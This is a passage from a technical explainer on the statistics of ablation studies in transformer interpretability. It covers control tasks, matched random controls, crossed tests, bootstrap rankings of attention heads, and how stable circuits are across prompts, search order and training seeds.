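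The first ratio is also very uncertain. If the control damage has a standard error of 0.001 nats, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.0015 to 0.0025. The ratio is 8 at the top of that range, grows without limit as the control damage falls toward zero, and is negative below zero. The difference between the two damages stays close to 0.02 across the range. A ratio is therefore worth reporting only when the control damage is clearly above its sampling error, and always alongside the two damages.

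Another weakness of the difference is that it depends on how much each loss can rise. GPT-2 small's loss on a random sequence falls by more than 12 nats when the sequence repeats. Few predictions in ordinary text can worsen by that much, so a disturbance that affects everything equally could still produce a large positive difference. Dividing each damage by the model's margin on that test helps, provided neither margin is close to zero.

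### The first half of a random sequence

The first copy of a repeated random sequence is a poor control for general damage, even though it comes from the same prompts and induction can't help with it. The intact model has almost no predictive ability there for ablation to damage. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and the intact model's loss on the first copy was 12.61. The model does worse than uniform guessing because it predicts English text. In Pythia-160M the loss was 24.55 nats, more than twice that of uniform guessing.

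General damage can even lower such a loss by making the model less confident in its wrong expectations. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed all 30 heads of one community from GPT-2 small, the loss on the first copy fell from 12.61 to 12.41 nats, while the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats. A researcher who used the first copy as the control would have concluded that there was no general damage, so a stable loss there does not rule it out. A rise still suggests general damage. In GPT-Neo-125M, an open model of similar size, removing the corresponding community raised the first-copy loss from 13.34 to 15.16 nats.

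Subtracting the loss on the second copy from the loss on the first doesn't separate task damage from general damage. This difference, the *induction gain*, is the study's main outcome. In one experiment on GPT-2 large, deleting the two coordinates of the residual stream with the largest activations raised the loss by 1.8 nats on ordinary text and from 0.26 to 0.46 on the second copy, so the model had become worse at both. But the loss on the first copy rose more, from 12.54 to 15.08, so the induction gain *increased* by 19%.

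### A second task

A better control is a task that doesn't involve copying but that the model does about as well as induction. This rules out the possibility that the ablation harms every task of that difficulty. A researcher studying induction might use factual recall or subject-verb agreement, choosing prompts whose correct answers have about the same clean loss as those of the induction prompts.

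The control task has to be about as hard as the target task because of ceiling effects. An ablation hardly raises the loss on prompts where the intact model is nearly certain of the right answer. If the control task is much easier, the same general disturbance will damage the target task more, and nearly every component will look selective for the target task. Matching only the average loss may not be enough, since an average can combine very easy prompts with very hard ones.

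Such tasks are hard to find. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. All five models scored 100% on the two-name task. They scored between 57% and 88% on evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", where guessing gives 50%. An ablation that reduced the weakest model to guessing would lower its score on the logic task by only 7 points, while the same drop on the two-name task would leave it at 93%.

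### Random heads from the same layers

Control tasks show what else an ablation harms. A *matched random control* tests whether ablating other heads would harm the target task just as much. The researcher ablates the same number of heads, drawn at random from the same layers because heads at different depths affect the output differently. If the random heads do much less damage, neither the number of heads ablated nor their layers can explain the damage from the original ablation.

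Xu, for example, experimented on a 124-million-parameter model that copies the GPT-2 small design and was trained on web text. Xu ranked the heads by how much their outputs varied across prompts over the course of training, zeroed the top six, and tested the model on the single-pair induction task with 2,000 prompts.

| Heads removed | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Six chosen heads | 0.85% |
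| Six random heads from the same layers | 10.6% |
| All heads in those layers | 0% |

Removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 15.25 points and removing the random ones lowered it by 5.5, a factor of 2.8 rather than the roughly four that the paper reports. The conclusion still holds, since the difference is about 195 correct answers out of 2,000. But removing six random heads reduced the model's accuracy by a third, so part of the damage from removing the chosen heads may be what removing any six heads in those layers would cause. The control also used only one random draw, and results can vary considerably between draws.

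Three of the six heads were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. These three may still matter as a group, since other previous-token heads could compensate when one is removed.

Ratios to random controls are as unreliable as ratios to control tasks. In OLMo 1B, zeroing random heads raised accuracy, which made the ratio negative, even though a control that does no harm should count in favour of the chosen heads. In OLMoE 1B-7B, the ratio was only 1.4. Xu suggests that the random heads came from layers with many other induction-related heads, which would make the control too strict.

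### When the random control fails

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* used two kinds of random control. One matched the community in size and in the number of heads per layer. The other matched it only in size and excluded its heads. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each ablation destroyed, with the median of five draws for the controls.

| Model | Heads in community | Community | Same layers | Outside community |
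|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The first two rows show the result a researcher would hope for. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads to sample, so 222 of the 443 "random" heads came from the community itself, and the 90.5% is weak evidence about random heads. The 2.9% in the last column is more informative, but those heads came from a different mix of layers, so this control doesn't rule out an effect of depth.

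Overlap can't explain the damage from the layer-matched control in GPT-Neo, because only two of its 32 heads belonged to the community. Ablating heads drawn entirely from outside the community still destroyed 63.5% of the gain. The study suggests that this model is fragile because a single dimension accounts for 43% of the variance in its residual stream. Such a dimension would also have a large influence on the normalisation scale. Removing almost any 32 heads seems to harm induction severely, so the 101.3% for the community is not evidence that those heads have a special role. The study treats GPT-Neo as a caveat. All of these ablations used means, so the result also shows that mean ablation can cause general damage.

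A group can also pass the random control and still do mostly general damage. Most heads and neurons matter little individually, so one that the whole model depends on will easily do more harm than a random one. The same study ranked neurons by how strongly their output vectors align with the inputs of the induction heads. It then mean-ablated the top 1,000 and compared them with random neurons from the same layers:

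| Model | Neurons | Induction gain destroyed | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Top 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.11 nats |
| GPT-2 small | Random | 0.1% | 0.05 nats |
| Pythia-160M | Top 1,000 | 37.1% | 1.42 nats |
| Pythia-160M | Random | 5.1% | 0.09 nats |

In both models, ablating the selected neurons damaged induction far more than ablating the random ones. In Pythia-160M, it also did about 16 times as much damage to ordinary text as ablating the random ones. The selected neurons in Pythia-160M seem more important than those in GPT-2 small if judged by induction alone, but much of their effect could be general. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the gain in either model, so no small group of these neurons was essential for induction.

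### Removing the whole layer

Removing every head in the chosen layers gives a rough upper limit for the damage that any selection from those layers can do. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, where all four chosen heads were in the first layer, the comparison is unusually complete:

| First-layer heads removed | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| Four chosen heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
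| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Ablating the chosen heads accounted for 69 of the 71 points lost when the whole layer was ablated, so the rest of the layer contributes little to the task once those heads are gone. Ablating them also harmed performance on ordinary text barely more than ablating the four control heads did, so little of their effect on recall can be general damage.

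The table doesn't quite support Xu's further conclusion that the other 12 heads contribute essentially nothing to recall. Removing the four chosen heads left little accuracy for the others to affect, and Xu does not report removing all 12 while keeping the four. Removing four of the 12 together made no difference, but the other eight could still matter as a group.

The damage from ablating a whole layer isn't a strict upper bound, because removing more heads can do less damage. In Pythia-160M, mean-ablating all of the community except its three induction heads destroyed 92.1% of the induction gain, while mean-ablating the entire community destroyed 86.2%. Near-total failure after ablating a whole layer also doesn't show that the damage is specific to the task. If ablating a random selection from the layer does almost as much harm, the researcher has shown only that the layer matters.

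### The crossed test

Removing a group of heads can raise the loss more on one task than on another because the first task is more fragile. Suppose that removing group X raises the loss by 2.0 nats on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2, and removing group Y raises the losses by 1.6 and 0.4 nats. Both groups raise the loss four times as much on task 1, and the simplest explanation is that task 1 is more fragile. There would be much better evidence that X is selective for task 1 if removing Y raised the losses by 0.3 and 1.2 nats, because X would then do more damage than Y to task 1 and less to task 2.

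| | Damage to task 1 | Damage to task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove X | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Remove Y, no crossing | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Remove Y, crossing | 0.3 | 1.2 |

A crossed result, in which ablating X harms task 1 more and ablating Y harms task 2 more, can't be explained by a difference in the amount of general damage alone. If both tasks got worse as general damage increased, X would have to do more general damage than Y to explain the result on task 1, but less to explain the result on task 2. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning about brain injuries and call the pattern a double dissociation. The tasks don't have to be equally difficult, as long as neither is at its ceiling or floor. Yin and Steinhardt found this pattern when they compared function-vector heads, which mattered more for few-shot accuracy, with induction heads, which mattered more for the token-loss difference.

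Li and Subramani ran a larger version with their six tasks: addition, logic, the two-name task, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. On each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every component's importance from gradients and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit contained the components in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks with 200 new prompts per task. A task's *specificity gap* is the drop in its accuracy when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate the other five circuits.

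They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components and once with neurons, using two ways of estimating importance. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Components | Estimate of importance | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 |
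| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Under zero ablation, removing the circuits in the first row did much more damage than removing random components, with an average difference of 56% of the intact model's accuracy. But ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task hardly more than ablating a different task's circuit, so the random control alone can't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Mean ablation gave nearly the same result, so the choice of zero as the replacement can't explain it.

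This is less damaging to rankings of single heads than it may appear, because every circuit in the first row includes more than half of its model's MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, the circuits contain little else. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and each of its six circuits includes between 19 and 24 of them, so any two circuits must overlap heavily. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up between half and three quarters of each circuit, but ablating the circuit still removes most of the MLP layers. Removing that many would severely impair the model on any task. The random control is also hard to interpret, because it was meant to contain the same mix of component types as the circuit, and too few MLP layers remain outside the circuit to allow that. In the Gemma models, relevance patching selects a much larger share of heads, and the gaps there were about 13 points. In the other three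 models, the gaps were close to zero.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, in line with the separation between domains that Han and colleagues found, but they differed greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, with integrated gradients, the circuit for the colour questions had about 6,900 neurons, while the circuits for the other tasks averaged about 1,200, so part of the gap for the colour questions may reflect the larger number of neurons removed. The harder set of science questions is better evidence, because removing its own circuit of only about 170 neurons did more harm to it than removing the other circuits, which averaged about 2,600. However, some of those 170 neurons may help to choose a letter rather than to answer the question, because the edited prompts used in the estimate for the science questions only reordered the answer options.

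Even when ablating a task's own circuit damages it most, ablating other tasks' circuits can also damage it. In the same model, the colour and science tasks lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy when their own neuron circuits were ablated, and 26% to 31% when other tasks' circuits were ablated. The two-name task was an exception at the neuron level, because ablating its own circuit left its accuracy unchanged.

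### Shared components can be part of the mechanism

Li and Subramani consider an objection to treating low specificity as a failure. A model may reuse the same operations for many tasks, in which case a shared component is "a feature, not a bug" and it is a mistake to expect each task to have its own circuit. Their results on Llama-3.2-3B partly support this objection. All six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. One of these heads gave 76% of its attention to the first token, which suggests a general role. Another gave 74% to the body of the prompt. It attended to digits in the addition task, to "true" and "false" in the logic task, and to names in the two-name task. Such a head could help with all of these tasks by fetching the information each one needs.

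A researcher who discarded every component with low selectivity could lose the previous-token heads, which are half of the induction mechanism. Knowing the previous word is useful for almost any prediction, so these heads may well have low selectivity. When Xu zeroed the eight or nine strongest in each of the three models with a billion active parameters, induction accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0% in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to 0% in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE 1B-7B.

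But overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't by itself show that the model uses the same method for both. Earlier research cited by Li and Subramani found that, in GPT-2 medium, the circuit for the two-name task shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. It concluded that the model solves both tasks in much the same way. Li and Subramani object that circuits also overlap between tasks as different as addition and science questions, where a common method is much less likely.

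Counterfactual ablation can help to separate the two cases. In "river seven coat lamp river", the previous-token head records at "seven" that the word before it was "river". Suppose a researcher makes it record "coat" at "seven" and "river" at "lamp" instead. If induction relies on that record, the model should now predict "lamp" after the second "river". Ablating a component that only keeps the normalisation scale steady, or holds attention on the first token, could ruin the prediction but could not redirect it to a particular word. A head that passes this test belongs in an account of induction even if removing it also harms predictions on ordinary text, though that harm would make it a poor target for someone who wants to remove only one ability from a model.

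## Variation within one model: prompts, replacement draws and random controls

Two researchers can run the same ablation code on the same model and get different rankings, simply because they drew different random sequences. The *sampling seed* is the random seed that fixes such draws while the weights stay the same. It can affect five parts of an experiment:

| Random choice | Does mean ablation remove it? |
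|---|---|
| Test prompts | No |
| Reference prompts behind the mean | No, but the effect shrinks as the reference set grows |
| Replacement activations in resampling | Yes |
| Components in the random control | No |
| Order in which a greedy search tries components | No, but it doesn't arise when components are ablated one at a time |

Mean ablation therefore completely removes only one source of variation, the randomness of the replacement activations. In the earlier example of a head B that outputs $+1$ or $-1$, resampling B gives a damage of 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. Over 100 prompts, the average damage of 2 has a standard error of 0.2. Mean-ablating B gives a damage of exactly 1 on every prompt.

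The mean itself still depends on the reference prompts. Suppose the prediction is linear in the activation, the loss is squared error, and the intact model makes no errors. If the researcher averages over $n$ independent reference prompts, the expected damage is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the component's contribution. With 50 reference prompts, the damage is 2% too high on average. With one, the "mean" is just a draw from another prompt, and the formula gives $2\sigma^2$, the same as resampling. The expected inflation is the same percentage for every component, so in this simple model it should rarely change a ranking. In a real model, the researcher can check by computing the means from new reference prompts and ranking the components again.

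### The standard error of a damage

A component's damage is an average over test sequences, so its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the damage across the $n$ sequences. The sequence is the right unit because predictions within one sequence depend on the same tokens and their errors tend to be correlated. Treating 100 sequences with 49 scored predictions each as 4,900 independent measurements could make the standard error up to seven times too small.

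Separate error bars for two heads don't show how reliable their order is. A hard sequence may raise the damage of both, so the error bars can overlap even when one head consistently matters more. The researcher should instead subtract the damages sequence by sequence,

$$D_s = \Delta_A(s) - \Delta_B(s),$$

and compute the standard error of the average $D_s$. The intact model's loss cancels, which leaves the loss with A ablated minus the loss with B ablated.

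Suppose the average gap is 0.02 nats and $D_s$ has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 sequences, the standard error is 0.03, and the heads will come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 900 sequences, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the gap equals two standard errors. Even then, only about half of samples that size would show a gap of two standard errors or more. Raising that share to 80% takes about 1,800 sequences.

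Pairing, or testing both heads on the same sequences, greatly reduces the number of sequences needed. If each head's damage has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two damages have a correlation of 0.82, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. Testing the heads on separate sequences would raise this to 0.71, and detecting the same gap would take 5,000 sequences per head instead of 900. With resampling, the researcher should also use the same replacement prompts for both heads.

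### A bootstrap for the whole ranking

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, too many to judge one by one. The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of the whole ranking from the damages the researcher has already stored:

1. Put the damages in a table with one row per sequence and one column per head. For GPT-2 small and 500 sequences, this is 72,000 numbers.
2. Draw 500 rows at random with replacement, so that some sequences appear several times and others not at all.
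3. Average each column and rank the heads by these averages.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times and keep all the rankings.

This needs no further runs of the model. Drawing whole rows preserves the pairing, since every head is always averaged over the same sequences.

A head's *rank interval* is the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks across the rankings, and its *top-k inclusion frequency* is the share of rankings in which it is among the first $k$. If the two heads in the example above are tenth and eleventh, with no other heads close to them, they swap places in about a quarter of the rankings from 100 sequences, so their top-10 inclusion frequencies are about 75% and 25%. Rank intervals can look alarmingly wide at the bottom of the list, where many heads have a damage near zero and their order is meaningless, so the intervals are best shown next to the damages.

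To compare two whole sets of components, such as the top ten from two bootstrap samples, researchers usually use the *Jaccard index*,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It falls faster than the share of common members. Two top-ten lists have an index of 0.82 if they share nine heads, 0.67 if they share eight and 0.54 if they share seven. The index expected by chance depends on the set size $k$. It is about 0.04 for two random sets of ten heads from GPT-2 small and about 0.33 for two random halves of the model's heads.

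The bootstrap makes a ranking look somewhat too stable, because every bootstrap sample shares the chance variation in the original data. Suppose none of the 144 heads had any effect, and their measured damages were independent and normally distributed. Top-ten lists from two fresh data sets would share 0.7 heads on average, but lists from two bootstrap samples of one data set would share about 2.8. For induction, ranking the heads again on freshly generated sequences is a better test. The bootstrap above also holds the reference means and any random controls fixed, so it doesn't include the variation they cause.

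### How much circuits change with the data

Most published measurements of this kind concern circuits, which are sets of connections between components, rather than head rankings. Méloux and colleagues first took exact measurements in GPT-2 small. For each prompt, they replaced the value each connection carried with its value from a corrupted prompt and recorded the change in the output. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect.

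An average over prompts can be precise despite this variation, which they treat as a sign of serious instability. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The gradient-based estimates that most circuit searches use were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

The researchers then drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the entire circuit search on each. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on tasks that included the two-name task and subject–verb agreement. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The averages ranged from 0.33, for the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, to 1.00, for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

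Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed results meets this minimum, with an index of 1.00. Small circuits are less likely to reach a fixed minimum because each changed connection lowers their index more. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the index to 0.71, and some of the circuits they found for the two-name task in Llama were about that small. Those circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on roughly two thirds of the prompts, so part of the instability may come from searches that never found a working circuit.

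Circuits changed less when Méloux and colleagues used newly generated prompts (mean index 0.790) or paraphrased ones (0.799) than when they resampled the original prompts. They take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust than the choice of individual connections. The result is hard to explain, though, because new prompts from the same distribution should change a circuit about as much as resampled ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two-name circuits also disagreed with the model on only 15% of the new prompts, compared with 66% under the bootstrap. The data sets probably differed in some other way, such as size or difficulty.

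The Jaccard index also gives every connection equal weight, which can hide a stable core. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small by varying the data and the search settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. About half of these were in at least 10% of the circuits, and the most common was in 92%. Inclusion frequencies are therefore a better guide than the average overlap to which parts of a circuit to trust.

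Some of the instability comes from how the search estimates effects. Wu and colleagues compared the usual method, EAP-IG, with their own, CEAP. Both move the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and record the gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, while CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change during that step. If an activation changes only while its gradient is zero, CEAP gives it a score of zero, but EAP-IG can give it a large one. They drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit from each. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

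The overlap figures in both papers are for connections whose effects were estimated from gradients, so they don't carry over directly to a ranking of single heads by measured damage. Such a ranking has no error from gradient estimation, and it compares 144 heads instead of tens of thousands of connections. But any top-$k$ list can still change when components near the cut-off cause similar damage, and how much it changes has to be measured for each ranking.

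Even gradient-based circuits can be stable across prompt samples. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether models expect a living agent or an inanimate cause to come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a noun like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They ran EAP-IG on three sets of 500 prompt pairs, drawn with different seeds, in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In every model, the overlap between the three circuits was 0.8 to 1.0.

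Méloux and colleagues had found less stable circuits in their larger models and concluded that reliable circuits are harder to find there. The result from Punzo and colleagues suggests that size is not the main obstacle. Punzo and colleagues used prompts that all followed one template and kept only pairs that the model got right by a clear margin, which probably raised the overlap. Their circuits were also large, at about 2% to 13% of all connections, so a few substitutions would barely affect the index. The high overlap shows that a search can be repeatable on uniform prompts, but the circuits transferred unevenly to related tests of animacy.

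### More prompts don't average out templates

Adding prompts reduces sampling error only for the mixture of prompts the researcher chose. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They report that circuits also differ between templates on the two-name and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

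This finding seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. However, they did not paraphrase the subject–verb task. They also averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues analysed prompts individually. A circuit based on an average can stay the same when the wording changes, even if individual prompts depend on different connections.

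Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, because a task can be phrased in endless ways. But if many templates share a few circuits, as the two groups in their figure suggest, most new templates may fall into groups that researchers already know.

The mixture of prompt templates can decide how heads rank. Suppose ablating head A adds 1 nat to the loss on repeated sequences and nothing on single-pair prompts, while ablating head B does the reverse. If 70% of the prompts are repeated sequences, A's mean damage is 0.7 nats and B's is 0.3, but at 30% the order reverses. The standard errors of these damages could be tiny in both cases. The researcher should therefore rank heads separately on each template before combining templates. A claim about unseen templates needs a bootstrap that resamples whole templates, and two or three templates are too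 few for that.

### One random control is not enough

The result of a random control can depend heavily on which heads are drawn. After one random set unexpectedly raised induction accuracy in Pythia 1B, Xu drew eight more sets for each of the three models with a billion active parameters. Every set matched, in each layer, the number of heads that attended to the correct position at least ten times as much as uniform attention would. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in percentage points.

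| Model | Intact | Original draw | Mean of eight further draws | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 8.20 | 0.65 to 28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.75 to 1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.49 | 3.85 to 15.60 |

In Pythia 1B, the eight further draws of random heads gave between 13 and 566 correct answers out of 2,000, compared with 81 (4.05%) for the intact model. If Xu had drawn only the set that gave 13, random heads would have seemed almost as important as the 11 selected heads, whose removal left no correct answers. The mean across the eight draws was 8.02%, but one draw accounts for most of the rise above the intact model, since the other seven average about 5.1%. Testing on more prompts wouldn't reduce this variation, because it comes from the choice of heads.

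OLMo 1B was much more consistent, and its original draw was typical. In OLMoE, all nine draws left accuracy at 3.85% or above, whereas the single control for the smaller group of four heads had lowered it to 1.30%. Xu attributed that drop to the choice of layers, but it may just reflect an unlucky draw.

Xu recommends at least five draws when a control's effect is large or in an unexpected direction, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. But a researcher with one draw can't know whether its small effect is typical. The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would still do more damage than all $m$ random sets with probability $1/(m+1)$, which is 50% with one draw, 11% with eight and 5% with 19. Running 19 controls adds little compute to a ranking that already takes 144 runs over the test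 set.

### Search order and equivalent circuits

A *greedy* search tries removing components or connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal does little harm. Its result can depend on the order in which it tries them, even without sampling noise. If two heads are interchangeable, for example, the search removes whichever it tries first and must then keep the other.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this with ACDC, a search that works backwards from the output through the layers and removes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. Heads within a layer run in parallel, so their order in the search is arbitrary. The researchers shuffled that order and left everything else unchanged. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 353 connections on average. Across all the circuits, 608 connections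 appeared in at least one, but only 174 appeared in every one. When the search replaced the values from removed connections with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections and had only 302 in common.

Chen and colleagues also used EAP, a gradient-based method that involves no random choices, and changed only the names in the prompts. This too produced different circuits, and the overlap fell as the search kept more connections. They argue that a circuit for the task should not depend on names that are irrelevant to the reasoning. But changing the names also creates a new sample of prompts, and any estimate based on a limited sample should vary somewhat. For induction, the random tokens play the same role as the names.

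Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that a model has many mechanisms for the same task. They trained a search to avoid connections it had already used and found two circuits for the two-name task with a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each circuit reached 100% accuracy with every other connection set to zero. The 96 connections the circuits shared may still be important, because removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though the rest of the other circuit was still in place.

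The two circuits look much more alike when compared by components instead of connections, with an index of 0.642. Comparing components is more relevant to a ranking of heads, but much of the agreement is due to the circuits' size. They used 67.7% and 73.0% of the components, and two random sets that large would have an index of about 0.54.

Two circuits with low overlap may also do the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined this on a task close to induction, in which the model is given A B C D ... A B C and must predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data and added a control that mixed tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

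Circuits from different bands differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't establish that the model copies rare tokens in a special way, because circuits from repeated draws within one band also differed, and connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In the four largest models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect real differences in small models that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two different rules. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which is a cut-off on inclusion frequency.

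The same test can be applied to a ranking of heads. If two samples of prompts give different top-ten lists, a researcher can ablate the ten heads in each list as a group on a third sample and compare the damage. Similar damage would mean that the task depends about equally on the two groups, even though the lists differ in which heads they include.

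## Variation between models trained from different seeds

A ranking can be stable across prompts and still apply to only one model. The *training seed* sets a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training data, so another seed produces a different network, even if the two perform equally well. Researchers rarely check whether their findings hold across seeds. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, notes that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we typically don't know whether it exists in a model trained from another seed.

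### Why head 3 has no counterpart

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't affect the result. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that moving a head's query, key, value and output matrices together to another slot only reorders the terms of the sum. A layer with 12 heads can therefore be arranged in 12! (about 479 million) ways without changing the model's predictions. This property is called *permutation symmetry*. MLP neurons have it too, provided each neuron's input vector, bias and output vector move together.

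Initialisation draws every head in a layer from the same distribution, and the usual training algorithms treat all heads alike. In a layer with 12 heads, an induction head is therefore equally likely to form at any of the 12 positions. Head 3 of layer 5 in one run is no more likely to resemble head 3 of layer 5 in another run than head 8 of that layer. Averaged over many seeds, the damage from ablating head 3 of layer 5 would approach the average damage for all heads in the layer.

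Layers can't be exchanged in this way. Layer 6 takes the output of layer 5 as input, so swapping the two changes the function the model computes. Layer numbers can therefore be compared across runs, although the same kind of head may still appear in different layers in two runs.

Two networks that compute the same function can look unrelated when their weights are compared position by position. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared layers of base models with the same layers after further training. The attention weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. Shuffling the heads of one copy, which leaves its function unchanged, lowered the similarity to between 0.07 and 0.15. Shuffling the MLP neurons lowered the similarity of the MLP weights from about 1 to 0.002.

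### What can be compared

Several quantities don't depend on how a run happens to number its components:

| Quantity | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Whether any head meets the definition of an induction head | Only finds functions the researcher thought to define |
| Layer | Damage from removing all heads in layer 5 | Hides how the heads divide the work |
| Number of components | Heads needed to reach 90% of the margin | Can change abruptly near the cut-off |
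| Sorted damages | The largest, second-largest and third-largest damage in each run | Heads of equal rank may do different things |

Suppose the three most important heads have damages of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1 nats in one run and 0.4 nats each in another. The totals are equal, but the first model relies mostly on one head and the second relies equally on all three. Averaging the sorted damages over runs preserves information about this concentration, which averaging by head number loses. As with the top neurons, the researcher should sort the heads on one set of prompts and measure their damage on another.

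The damage from removing a head can depend greatly on how many heads perform the same function. In the earlier examples, removing an induction head raised the loss by 9.1 nats in a model with one such head and by about 0.06 nats in a model with two. If the two models came from different seeds, the top induction head would seem 150 times as important in the first, although both models copy equally well and by the same method.

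### Matching heads across runs

Following a particular kind of head from run to run requires a way to pair heads. Much of the work on pairing comes from research on merging separately trained models. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) runs both models on the same text and correlates the outputs of every possible pair of heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also considers matching by weights and learning the match by optimisation. It rotates one model's residual stream to align with the other's, because separately trained models may use different directions for the same information.

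Attention patterns are easier to compare, since their rows and columns are token positions, which are the same for every model that uses the same tokeniser. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures, with 50 seeds each for models of 2 to 8 layers and 5 for models of GPT-2 small's size. They gave each head a stability score in three steps:

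1. Compare the head's attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts.
2. Keep the similarity of the best match.
3. Average this value over all the other runs.

In an 8-layer model, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, particularly in deeper models. When heads could match a head in any layer, most still matched one at the same depth, but matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out. In the deeper models, AdamW, a training algorithm that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, gave heads that were more stable across seeds than Adam did, with almost no change in performance.

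A head can score highly even if no specialised head has recurred. The method allows several heads to share one match, so a head that attends mostly to the first token will score highly if the other runs contain any such head. Bali and colleagues found that the least stable layers also had the most distinctive heads, which is what this effect would produce. Short prompts can also raise the score, because the first token can attend only to itself. Even two heads that otherwise never attend to the same position have a similarity of 1/5 on a 5-token prompt, compared with 1/50 on a 50-token prompt. This may explain some of the decline in stability that the paper reports for longer prompts.

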